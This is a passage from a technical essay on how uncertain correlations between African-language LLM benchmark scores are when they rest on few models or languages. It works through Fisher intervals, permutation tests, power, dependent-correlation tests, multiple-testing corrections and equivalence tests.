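Here $\mu_b$ is the average score on benchmark b, $u_{bm}$ is how much better or worse model m does than average, and $v_{bl}$ is how much easier or harder language l is for all models. The term $w_{bml}$ is model m's particular strength or weakness in language l, and $\varepsilon_{bml}$ is noise. The researcher assumes that each set of u, v and w terms comes from a bell curve centred on zero, rather than treating every term as a separate unknown, and estimates each set's spread and its correlation between two benchmarks. The correlation of the u terms shows whether models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the other. The correlations of the v and w terms together show whether the benchmarks agree on which languages are easier, and whether that agreement is common to all models or specific to each.

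A rough version of this is possible with the English and native-language scores on Afri-MCQA by averaging over models as well as over languages:

| Source of the differences | Sum of products | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Models, averaged over languages | 8,982 | 0.99 |
| Languages, averaged over models | -157 | -0.11 |
| What remains for each model in each language | 264 | 0.51 |
| All 50 pairs of scores | 9,089 | 0.78 |

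The within-model correlation of 0.05 combines a slightly negative part and a moderately positive one. Neither part is robust, because the negative sign is due to Sesotho and more than half of the 264 comes from Gemini's scores in Zulu and Sesotho, which also changed a lot when Tonja and colleagues removed the country name from the prompt. The table is still more useful than the single correlation because it shows which scores to check.

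Several groups have fitted full statistical models of this kind to multilingual scores. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that the leftover errors varied more in some languages than in others, which their statistical model did not allow for. They suggest that interactions between languages and language models, or between languages and tasks, may be responsible. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEPART* that the statistical model had no such interactions. It could rank languages by difficulty but could not show that a language was unusually hard for one language model.

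Uppadhyay and colleagues added the interactions and applied the method to seven open-weight models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages. On benchmarks of knowledge and understanding, differences between models that held across benchmarks made up 66.7% of the variation in scores, and differences specific to one model on one benchmark made up 13.6%. On reasoning benchmarks, the shares were 12.7% and 46.3%. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the expected correlation across models between two benchmarks of the same kind, which is roughly 0.83 for knowledge and understanding and 0.22 for reasoning. With only seven models these are loose estimates, but they suggest that the correlation across models depends heavily on the kind of benchmark.

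Differences between languages may be easier to predict when all models share them. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested open-weight models on matched mathematics problems in 15 languages. Features such as the amount of web text in a language and its grammatical distance from English helped explain 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to one model in one language. A low score specific to one model in one language is therefore hard to predict from general facts about the language.

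Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted their model to individual answers rather than percentages. Each answer is right or wrong, so the equation predicts the log odds of a correct answer, and it includes a term for the difficulty of each problem. This approach works well when every language has the same problems, as in AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU. In Afri-MCQA each country has its own questions, so the term for Zulu would reflect both how well language models read Zulu and how hard the South African questions are.

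*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) presents each question in the regional language and in English, and its statistical model has separate terms for question difficulty and the switch of language. The same design would suit Afri-MCQA, which already has both versions of every question. If researchers had the individual answers, they could use the English versions to estimate the difficulty of each country's set, then check whether the extra loss in the native language correlates with AfriXNLI scores. This would test the role of language better than the published correlations, in which difficult questions and poor reading both lower the score.

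No statistical model can make up for having too few language models or languages. Resck and colleagues note that their estimate of the effect of a language's resources rests on eight languages, however many answers they collected. Likewise, the correlation of the u terms for Tonja and colleagues' data would rest on five models, one of them an outlier, so its range of uncertainty would be very wide.

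### The parallel with differences between people

Psychologists have a similar dispute about intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the standard explanation is that people differ on an unobserved variable. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their scores, but that a statistical model of those differences does not describe how any one person produces an answer.

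Borsboom and colleagues argue that the claim "a less intelligent Einstein would have done worse on an intelligence test" only compares Einstein with other people who are less intelligent, though it seems to concern something inside Einstein. To learn how one person's abilities vary together, a researcher would have to test that person many times and analyse the variation over time. The result need not resemble the pattern between people, and a statistical model that fits a population well can fail to describe most of its members.

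In their view, height differs from intelligence. A taller person can reach a higher shelf, and so can a shorter person in platform shoes. Changing one person's height has the same effect as replacing that person with someone taller, but nobody has shown the same for intelligence.

Weinberger disputed the distinction in 2015, arguing that if an unobserved variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. In the reply *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such statistical models.

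In benchmark data, models correspond to people, and one model's scores in different languages correspond loosely to one person's scores on repeated tests. Whatever makes Gemini better than Qwen on all three benchmarks may not be what makes Hausa easier than Twi for either model. The comparison is loose because a person tested twice takes much the same test, while Afri-MCQA has different questions in Hausa and Twi.

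Researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can train a language model further, as in *AfriqueLLM*, and test it again. If training on more Twi text raised a model's Twi scores on both AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA, but didn't change its scores in languages left out of the added training, that would be evidence about what happens within one model, which comparing Gemini with Qwen cannot provide.

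## How uncertain a correlation from five or ten cases is

The correlations that Tonja and colleagues published use nine or ten languages each, and the across-model figures calculated from their averages use only five models. Another team could reasonably have picked other languages or models, and its correlations would have differed without either team making a mistake. This sampling variation shrinks as the number of cases grows, and it is large with five or ten cases.

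GPT-4o's scores on AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU show how uncertain a correlation from five languages is. Adding Igbo to the five languages in the earlier worked example makes six, which gives six possible sets of five.

| Language left out | r over the other five |
|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 |
| Zulu | 0.86 |
| Igbo | 0.83 |
| Yoruba | 0.82 |
| Hausa | 0.81 |
| Twi | 0.16 |

The correlation almost disappears if Twi is left out, but remains strong if any other single language is left out.

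A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. The true value here is the correlation across a much larger population of cases, such as all the African languages that could be tested. The method assumes that the cases are a random draw from that population, but the ten shared languages are not, because Tonja and colleagues chose languages with many speakers. The interval doesn't account for any bias this choice introduces.

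### Fisher's transformation

Because r cannot go above 1, estimates of a strong correlation have more room to fall short than to overshoot. If the true correlation is 0.9, an estimate can be too low by 0.3 but not too high by 0.3. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting r to another scale, z, which has no upper limit:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale the estimates roughly follow a bell curve around the true value. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, depends only on the number of cases:

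$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.5 and ten cases, the interval takes four steps:

1. Convert r to z: ½ ln(1.5 / 0.5) = 0.549.
2. Find the standard error: 1 / √7 = 0.378.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. This gives -0.192 and 1.290.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ - 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1), which gives -0.19 and 0.86.

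So a correlation of 0.5 from ten cases is compatible with a slightly negative true correlation and with a very strong positive one. The same r gives these intervals at other sample sizes:

| Number of cases | 95% interval for r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 | -0.68 to 0.96 |
| 10 | -0.19 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With five cases, the interval excludes very few possible correlations. It narrows slowly as the sample grows. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many cases.

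### Intervals for the published correlations

The published correlations are Spearman correlations, which need a slightly larger standard error. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

The adjustment matters most for strong correlations. For Gemma 3n 4B, ρ between the two controls is 0.88, and the adjustment raises the standard error from 0.378 to 0.445. The table uses this formula for all fifteen published values, based on nine languages for the AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA pair and ten for the other two pairs.

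| Model | AfriXNLI with AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI with Afri-MCQA | AfriMMLU with Afri-MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B | 0.684 (0.01 to 0.93) | 0.261 (-0.50 to 0.79) | 0.373 (-0.36 to 0.82) |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 0.880 (0.46 to 0.98) | 0.636 (-0.13 to 0.93) | 0.463 (-0.27 to 0.86) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.254 (-0.46 to 0.77) | -0.388 (-0.85 to 0.40) | 0.236 (-0.47 to 0.76) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.426 (-0.31 to 0.84) | 0.316 (-0.46 to 0.82) | 0.479 (-0.25 to 0.86) |
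| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.831 (0.32 to 0.97) | -0.248 (-0.79 to 0.51) | -0.222 (-0.75 to 0.48) |

All ten intervals for Afri-MCQA include zero, as expected for non-significant correlations, but seven also extend above 0.75. The argument about cultural knowledge depends on a weak correlation between Afri-MCQA and the controls, and for most of these models the data are also compatible with a strong one.

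The significant correlations are uncertain too. For Gemma 3n 2B, the true correlation between the controls could be anywhere from close to zero to above 0.9. Testing whether the controls correlate more strongly with each other than with Afri-MCQA requires a separate calculation of the uncertainty in the difference between the two correlations.

These intervals are approximate. Bonett and Wright tested their formula on 20,000 simulated samples for each combination of ρ and sample size, and the 95% intervals covered the true value between 94.0% and 95.8% of the time. Their smallest samples had 20 cases, so they did not test the formula on samples as small as nine or ten languages. For Pearson correlations, they repeat a 1938 recommendation to use Fisher's interval only with at least 25 cases.

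### Every possible ranking of five models

With five models, the chance of each rank correlation can be calculated exactly by listing every possible order. If the two benchmarks are unrelated, then for any given order of the models on one, all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders on the other are equally likely. Only one of them matches the first order exactly and gives ρ = 1. Four differ by a swap of two neighbouring models and give ρ = 0.9. Three differ by two such swaps that don't overlap and give ρ = 0.8.

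| ρ | Orders with exactly this ρ | Orders with this ρ or higher | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 14 | 0.233 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 21 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 27 | 0.450 |

The two-sided p-value also counts negative correlations at least as strong. For ρ = 0.9, ten of the 120 possible orders count, so the p-value is 0.083. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal gives a p-value below 0.05.

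This is called an exact permutation test. By this test, none of the across-model rank correlations in the previous section (0.50, 0.80 and 0.90) is significant. The formula that converts ρ to t works well enough for ten languages, but with five cases it gives a p-value of 0.037 for ρ = 0.9, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly report a significant result.

Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 2 / 24 = 0.083, and no rank correlation over the four small models alone could be significant at the 0.05 level. The test also assumes that the models are independent, which is doubtful for two Gemma models and two Qwen models.

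### Outliers and the bootstrap

Fisher's formula assumes that the two sets of scores together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Bonett and Wright review a long dispute over how much this assumption matters. Early simulations suggested that even large departures from the bell curve have little effect on r, but later work found that this holds only when the two variables are unrelated. When they are related, unusually extreme values can seriously distort the interval.

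Gemini makes the five-model data depart from a bell curve about as far as possible. The correlation between AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA is r = 0.97, with a Fisher interval from 0.61 to above 0.99. Fisher's formula uses only r and n, so the interval can look like solid evidence of a strong correlation even though it ignores Gemini's influence. Without Gemini, the interval runs from -0.82 to 0.99.

A common alternative is the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with resampling. With five models, a computer draws five at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates r, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve, and it can reveal whether one case strongly affects r. Gemini is missing from about a third of the resamples,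 so the range also reflects values of r calculated without it.

But the bootstrap can only reuse the cases it has. Nearly one in ten resamples of five models contain only one or two different models. With two, r is always 1 or -1 because two points lie on a straight line, and with one, r can't be calculated. Resampling also can't show how a sixth model would have changed the result. In the GPT-4o example, someone who had left out Twi could not learn from resampling the other five languages that adding it would raise r from 0.16 to 0.81.

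A related check leaves out each case in turn and recalculates the correlation. This finds influential cases but is a poor guide to the overall uncertainty. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the effects of changes in a company, compared the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on 33 real changes. The correlation was 0.92 and stayed at or above 0.90 whichever model was left out, but the lower end of the bootstrap interval was 0.50.

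What the bootstrap resamples also matters. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. They computed bootstrap intervals by resampling the test items, such as the claims a model had to argue for, so the intervals show how much the agreement between tests might change with different items but the same models. To check the influence of the models, they left out each one in turn.

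For Afri-MCQA, resampling the roughly 500 questions in each language would likewise give a range for these ten languages, but it would not show what to expect in another language.

### How often ten languages would reveal a real correlation

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, which is 0.549 on Fisher's scale. With ten cases the standard error is 0.378, so the true value lies 1.45 standard errors above zero. A significant result needs an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, about half a standard error more than the true value. This happens about 31% of the time, so more than two thirds of such studies would not detect the correlation.

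For 80% power, the true value has to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero, so

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{0.549}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

A rule of thumb gives a similar answer. According to the *Table of sample sizes required for tests* from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, 8/r² cases give at least 80% power for a Pearson correlation, which is 32 cases for r = 0.5. Spearman correlations need slightly more.

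So each non-significant correlation with Afri-MCQA is weak evidence on its own. The ten together would be stronger evidence if the tests were independent. In that case, if every true correlation were 0.5, the chance that none would be significant would be only about 3%. But the tests are far from independent, because all five models were tested on the same languages and questions, and each model's Afri-MCQA scores are used in two of the correlations. Unusually hard South African questions, for example, could lower several of the correlations at once.

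If the controls covered all 15 Afri-MCQA languages, the power to detect a correlation of 0.5 would rise from 31% to about 48%, but the interval around an observed 0.5 would still run from -0.02 to 0.81. Reaching 29 languages would require new Afri-MCQA questions, photographs and reviewers for 14 more. Testing more models on the same ten languages would not add cases to any within-model correlation.

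### Why significant estimates tend to be too large

With ten cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive estimate is therefore too high. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error. The exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true value. A significant estimate with the wrong sign is a Type S (sign) error.

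Fisher's approximation gives both kinds of error for a correlation over ten cases:

| True correlation | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Cases needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.71 | 22% | 783 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 0.72 | 2% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.74 | under 1% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 63% | 0.78 | under 1% | 14 |

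The significant estimates in the third column average between 0.7 and 0.8 whether the true correlation is 0.1 or 0.7, because the sample size sets the threshold for significance. A reader who knows only that a correlation over ten languages was significant and came to 0.75 therefore knows little about how strong the relationship is.

These calculations need an assumed true correlation, and Gelman and Carlin regard finding a plausible one as the main difficulty. They recommended doing the calculations both before and after collecting data. But *Type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (Lakens, 2025) points out that Gelman later described their value as rhetorical and would not use them in practice. The objection to using them in practice is fair if someone picks a single true value and uses it to "correct" a published result. The table avoids this by covering a range of true values.

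Exaggerated correlations mislead readers most when researchers publish only their significant results. Tonja and colleagues published all fifteen correlations, so readers can avoid the exaggeration. The three significant correlations between the controls average 0.80. All five average 0.62, which is the better summary because it includes the models for which the correlation was weak.

### Advice on the number of cases

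In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of models affects agreement between benchmarks. They collected published scores for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, they drew random subsets of the models with scores on both, calculated the agreement in each subset and measured how much it varied. Their main measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

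In the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of τ was close to 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included. The variation fell as the subsets grew, partly because large subsets drawn from a limited pool share most of their models. The experiment therefore probably understates how much τ would differ between two separate sets of models.

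Agreement also depends on how similar the models are. Perlitz and colleagues found lower agreement when they drew models next to each other in the rankings than when they drew the same number at random, especially in small subsets. They therefore recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of quality, and reporting separate figures for models of similar strength.

They also recommend comparing a new benchmark with the combined results of several established ones, since a single reference can mislead. Over the same 20 models, AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench. They advise against fixed cutoffs for "high" agreement because Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than τ for the same data, which makes a cutoff of 0.7 much easier to pass with r than with τ. Following all the advice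 cut the average standard deviation of the agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.10. Their software package, BenchBench, automates the procedure.

Ten models is still a low minimum. For a τ of 0.5 over ten models, the formula in Bonett and Wright gives an interval from about 0.02 to 0.79. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite the advice from Perlitz and colleagues and use fifteen models. They calculate that, with fifteen models and a true correlation near zero, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27, which is small enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.33 for ten cases and 0.5 for five.

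In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, the psychologists Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) concluded that typical studies need many more cases, close to 250. They simulated studies that add one participant at a time, recalculated r after each, and looked for the point after which r stays within a set distance of the true value. A misplaced parenthesis in their code meant that the simulations measured this distance in r when they were meant to use Fisher's scale. Schönbrodt later posted corrected code as nicebread's *corEvol*.

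Bonett and Wright got nearly the same number with a different method. They calculated that a confidence interval only 0.2 wide requires 246 cases for a Spearman correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.9 requires only 27, because estimates of strong correlations vary less from sample to sample.

Ten cases may be enough to notice a very strong correlation, about thirty to detect a moderate one, and about 250 to measure a moderate one precisely. IrokoBench covers only 17 African languages, so that precision is not yet possible across languages. It is more realistic across models, since hundreds are available for testing.

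### What recent studies accept

Many benchmark comparisons use about ten models or fewer. *BenchBrowser* (2026) uses eight open-weight models to check whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability agree. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven and calls an average τ above 0.7 high, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and anything lower low. With eleven models, a τ of 0.55 between two benchmarks has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.80, which covers parts of all three bands. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only partly, because each comparison uses the same eleven models.

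A correlation from a large table of published scores can also be based on few models, because most models have scores on only some benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) analyses a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with about a third of the scores available. Smola calls it "estimation-limited", meaning that too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, a chart covering 17 benchmarks, requires at least five models for each pair. Perlitz and colleagues used the same minimum to choose benchmarks for their analysis, although they recommend ten.

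*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also includes correlations between benchmarks that share as few as five models. It uses scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the scores missing, to test whether models have something like the general ability that psychologists infer from human test scores. Eight benchmarks had enough shared models to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with an average of 0.82. The lowest was between WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, and MATH, a set of competition math problems. If that correlation came from only five models, its 95% interval would run from -0.73 to 0.95. With five models, the interval for a correlation of 0.96 would still extend down to 0.51.

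The "rise and fall" in the title comes from splitting the models into four periods, which makes the samples even smaller. The last column in the table below is a new calculation that treats each average as if it were a single correlation.

| Period | Models | Average r among four benchmarks | 95% interval for a single r of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | cannot be calculated |
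| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | -0.05 to 0.96 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | -0.91 to 0.98 |

With three models, n - 3 is zero, so Fisher's formula gives no interval. With four, the interval covers almost the whole range from -1 to 1. Krakauer acknowledges the problem, describes the results as provisional and does not claim statistical support for the pattern in the last period.

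The evidence from the two middle periods is better. To remove any real relationship between the benchmarks, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, then measured how well a single common pattern accounted for the real and shuffled scores. In both periods, that pattern was stronger in the real data than in all but a few of the shuffles. Seven or eight models were therefore enough to show that the benchmarks were related, but not to measure how closely.

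## Why a significant and a non-significant correlation may not differ

Tonja and colleagues contrast the significant correlations between the two controls with the non-significant ones that involve Afri-MCQA. Each of the fifteen p-values tests a single correlation against zero, and none tests one correlation against another. The contrast therefore does not show that Afri-MCQA has less in common with the controls than they have with each other, though a reader may take it that way.

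Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, warned against concluding that two results differ because one is significant and the other is not. In a blog post with almost the same title, Gelman gave the example of two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is significant, with a p-value of 0.012, and the second is not, since it only equals its standard error. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily have produced it.

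This is a bigger problem than the arbitrariness of the 0.05 threshold. Gelman pointed out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that most researchers would call a p-value of 0.005 very strong evidence and ignore one of 0.2. Yet if two identical experiments gave those p-values, the difference between their estimates would be only 1.1 times its standard error.

The Afri-MCQA correlations include a much closer pair. For Gemma 3n 2B, the correlation between the two controls is 0.684, with a p-value of 0.029. For Gemma 3n 4B, the correlation between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA is 0.636, with a p-value of 0.065. Only the first is significant, partly because it uses ten languages and the second uses nine. A correlation has to reach 0.632 to be significant with ten languages and 0.666 with nine. With ten languages, a correlation of 0.636 would have had a p-value of 0.048.

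### Testing the difference between two correlations

The argument about cultural knowledge requires testing, within each model, whether the correlation between AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU is higher than the one between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA. Both correlations use the same AfriXNLI scores, so an unusual score in one language can affect both, and a test that treats the correlations as independent gets the uncertainty wrong.

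Steiger (1980), in *Tests for comparing elements of a correlation matrix*, reviewed tests for this situation and recommended several for medium to large samples. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, later proposed a simpler one. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU, $r_2$ the one between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA, and $r_{12}$ the one between AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ for $r_1$ and $r_2$ on Fisher's scale, and $q$ for the average of $r_1^2$ and $r_2^2$,

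$$Z = (z_1 - z_2)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2(1-r_{12})h}}, \qquad h = \frac{1-fq}{1-q}, \qquad f = \frac{1-r_{12}}{2(1-q)}$$

Z is the difference measured in standard errors, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level. The third correlation, $r_{12}$, affects how much $r_1$ and $r_2$ vary together by chance. If AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA rank the languages almost identically, $r_1$ and $r_2$ will rise and fall together from sample to sample, so even a small gap between them is informative.

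For Gemma 3n 2B, the three correlations are 0.684, 0.261 and 0.373. Only nine languages have scores on all three benchmarks, so n = 9.

1. On Fisher's scale, 0.684 becomes 0.837 and 0.261 becomes 0.267. The difference is 0.569, using unrounded values.
2. The average of the squares is q = (0.468 + 0.068) / 2 = 0.268, which gives f = 0.428 and h = 1.209.
3. Then Z = 0.569 × √(6 / (2 × 0.627 × 1.209)) = 1.13.

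The table gives the results for all five models. The intervals are for the difference on the ordinary correlation scale. They use Zou's method, which is included in *cocor*, a free software package for comparing correlations (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015).

| Model | AfriXNLI with AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI with Afri-MCQA | Difference (95% interval) | Z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B | 0.684 | 0.261 | 0.42 (-0.28 to 1.14) | 1.13 | 0.26 |
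| Gemma 3n 4B | 0.880 | 0.636 | 0.24 (-0.16 to 0.92) | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.254 | -0.388 | 0.64 (-0.26 to 1.23) | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.11 (-0.60 to 0.80) | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.831 | -0.248 | 1.08 (0.16 to 1.65) | 2.25 | 0.02 |

For both Gemma models, the correlation between the controls is significant and the one with Afri-MCQA is not, yet the two correlations do not differ significantly. The same thing happens in an example from Meng and colleagues. Among fifteen psychologists running an experiment, a professional manner correlated at 0.63 with how far their expectations influenced the results, while friendliness correlated at -0.03. Only the first correlation is significant, but the 95% confidence interval for their difference includes zero.

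Gemini's results do support the reading by Tonja and colleagues. Its two correlations differ by more than chance would usually produce, and this does not depend on the choice of test. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, used simulations to compare ten tests for differences between correlations and found five acceptable. Of these, García-Pérez ranked an older test by Williams first and the one by Meng and colleagues fourth. Williams's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for Gemini.

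Meng and colleagues advise using a fuller formula when a correlation reaches about 0.8. For Gemini, this formula raises Z to 2.37. All these tests are for Pearson correlations, and a rough allowance for the extra uncertainty of Spearman correlations lowers Z to about 2.2. Gemini's unstable Afri-MCQA scores in Zulu and Sesotho are a bigger weakness in this comparison than the statistical method.

A researcher can also compare the controls with the third pair, AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA. Z is then 2.19 for Gemini, 1.97 for Gemma 3n 4B, and below 1 for the other three models. The Gemma 3n 4B result is borderline. The fuller formula raises it to 2.13, and the allowance for ranks lowers it to about 1.9. So there is some evidence of a real difference for two of the five models, but for Gemma 3n 4B it depends on which pair and formula the researcher chooses.

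The non-significant differences are not evidence that the correlations are equal. Suppose the true correlation were 0.8 between the two controls and 0.3 between Afri-MCQA and each control, which would fit the argument about cultural knowledge well. With nine languages, the test would detect that difference only about 31% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 25 languages. In a made-up example with 291 people, Diedenhofen and Musch found a significant difference between correlations of 0.32 and 0.10, even though that gap is only about half as large as the one for Gemma 3n 2B.

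Even these figures depend on the formulas working with nine cases. Neither García-Pérez nor *A Monte Carlo evaluation of tests for comparing dependent correlations* (2003) simulated samples smaller than 20. For each model, two of the three correlations also use ten languages, while the third uses nine. Publishing the control scores for each language would let other researchers recalculate all three on the same nine languages.

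### Fifteen tests at once

A researcher who runs many tests should expect some significant results by chance. If all fifteen true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 - 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, here 15, which lowers the threshold to 0.0033. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 15, the next with 0.05 / 14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods work even when the tests are related, as these are.

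| Correlation between the controls | Published p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 4B, 0.880 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.831 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | Yes |
| Gemma 3n 2B, 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | No |

Gemini's correlation only just passes the corrections, and its published p-value is probably too low. The formula that converts ρ to t is adequate for p-values near 0.05 but underestimates very small ones when there are only ten cases. When the p-value is calculated from all possible orders of the ten languages, Gemini's correlation of 0.83 has a p-value of about 0.005, which fails both corrections. The correlation for Gemma 3n 4B has a p-value of about 0.002 by the same method and still passes.

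The corrections guard against false discoveries, but they also make more correlations non-significant. After correction, the controls, AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU, no longer correlate significantly for Gemma 3n 2B. Someone who takes non-significance as a sign that two benchmarks have little in common would now have to conclude this about the controls too, although the scores have not changed.

The comparisons between correlations also need a correction. With five models, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and Gemini's p-value of 0.02 does not meet it. Gemini's result still gives some support, though less, because the correction is strict and the difference is in the direction Tonja and colleagues expected.

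### Pooling the five models

All five differences in the table are positive, which looks like stronger evidence than any one difference alone. A standard way to combine five independent Z values is to add them and divide by √5. This gives 6.16 / 2.24 = 2.76, with a p-value of 0.006.

But these Z values are not independent, because the five models were tested on the same languages and questions. On the native-language Afri-MCQA questions, the scores of Gemma 3n 2B and 4B across the ten shared languages have a Pearson correlation of 0.97, and the scores of the two Qwen models have a correlation of 0.84. Testing Gemma 3n 4B after 2B therefore adds little information about which languages are hard.

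Let c be the average correlation between the five Z values, meaning how far chance would move them together if the researchers repeated the study with new languages. The variance of their sum is then 5 + 20c, and the combined result becomes

$$Z = \frac{6.16}{\sqrt{5+20c}}$$

Z falls to 1.95, just below the threshold, if c = 0.25, and to 1.59 (p = 0.11) if c = 0.5. The published data don't allow an estimate of c, so the combined evidence could be fairly strong or quite weak.

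Treating five models in ten languages as fifty cases causes the same problem. A correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of 0.40 with ten independent cases and 0.03 with fifty. If cases are counted this way, testing more models on the same ten languages would eventually make almost any correlation significant, without showing whether it holds in other languages.

It is better to resample whole languages, keeping the five models' scores for each language together. If Twi is left out of a resample, it is left out for every model. The resulting interval reflects the small number of languages, although with only ten, the bootstrap has the limits described earlier. A crossed-effects model can also account for the shared languages.

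### What would show that a correlation is small

A non-significant correlation may be weak, or the study may be too small to detect a strong one. To show that a correlation is weak, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a bound below which a correlation would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that bound. The interval is usually 90%, because the method tests each end separately at the 5% level.

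For Afri-MCQA, a reasonable bound might be 0.3 in either direction. At a correlation of 0.3, the language ranking on a control accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ranking on Afri-MCQA.

Nine languages can't meet this standard whatever their scores. The narrowest possible result around zero comes from an observed correlation of exactly zero, and its 90% interval would still run from -0.59 to 0.59. Even with all 17 African languages in IrokoBench, it would run from -0.41 to 0.41. The number of languages needed depends on the bound:

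| Bound | Languages needed if the observed correlation is exactly 0 | Languages needed for an 80% chance of success if the true correlation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 to 0.5 | 12 | 32 |
| -0.3 to 0.3 | 32 | 93 |
| -0.2 to 0.2 | 69 | 212 |

The last column is the more realistic guide for planning a study, because an observed correlation is rarely exactly zero even when the true correlation is zero.

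A confidence interval can also show whether the difference between two correlations exceeds a threshold set in advance, as Diedenhofen and Musch note. Showing that the controls correlate more strongly with each other by at least 0.2 would require the whole interval to lie above 0.2. Even Gemini, the clearest case, falls slightly short, because its interval starts at 0.16.

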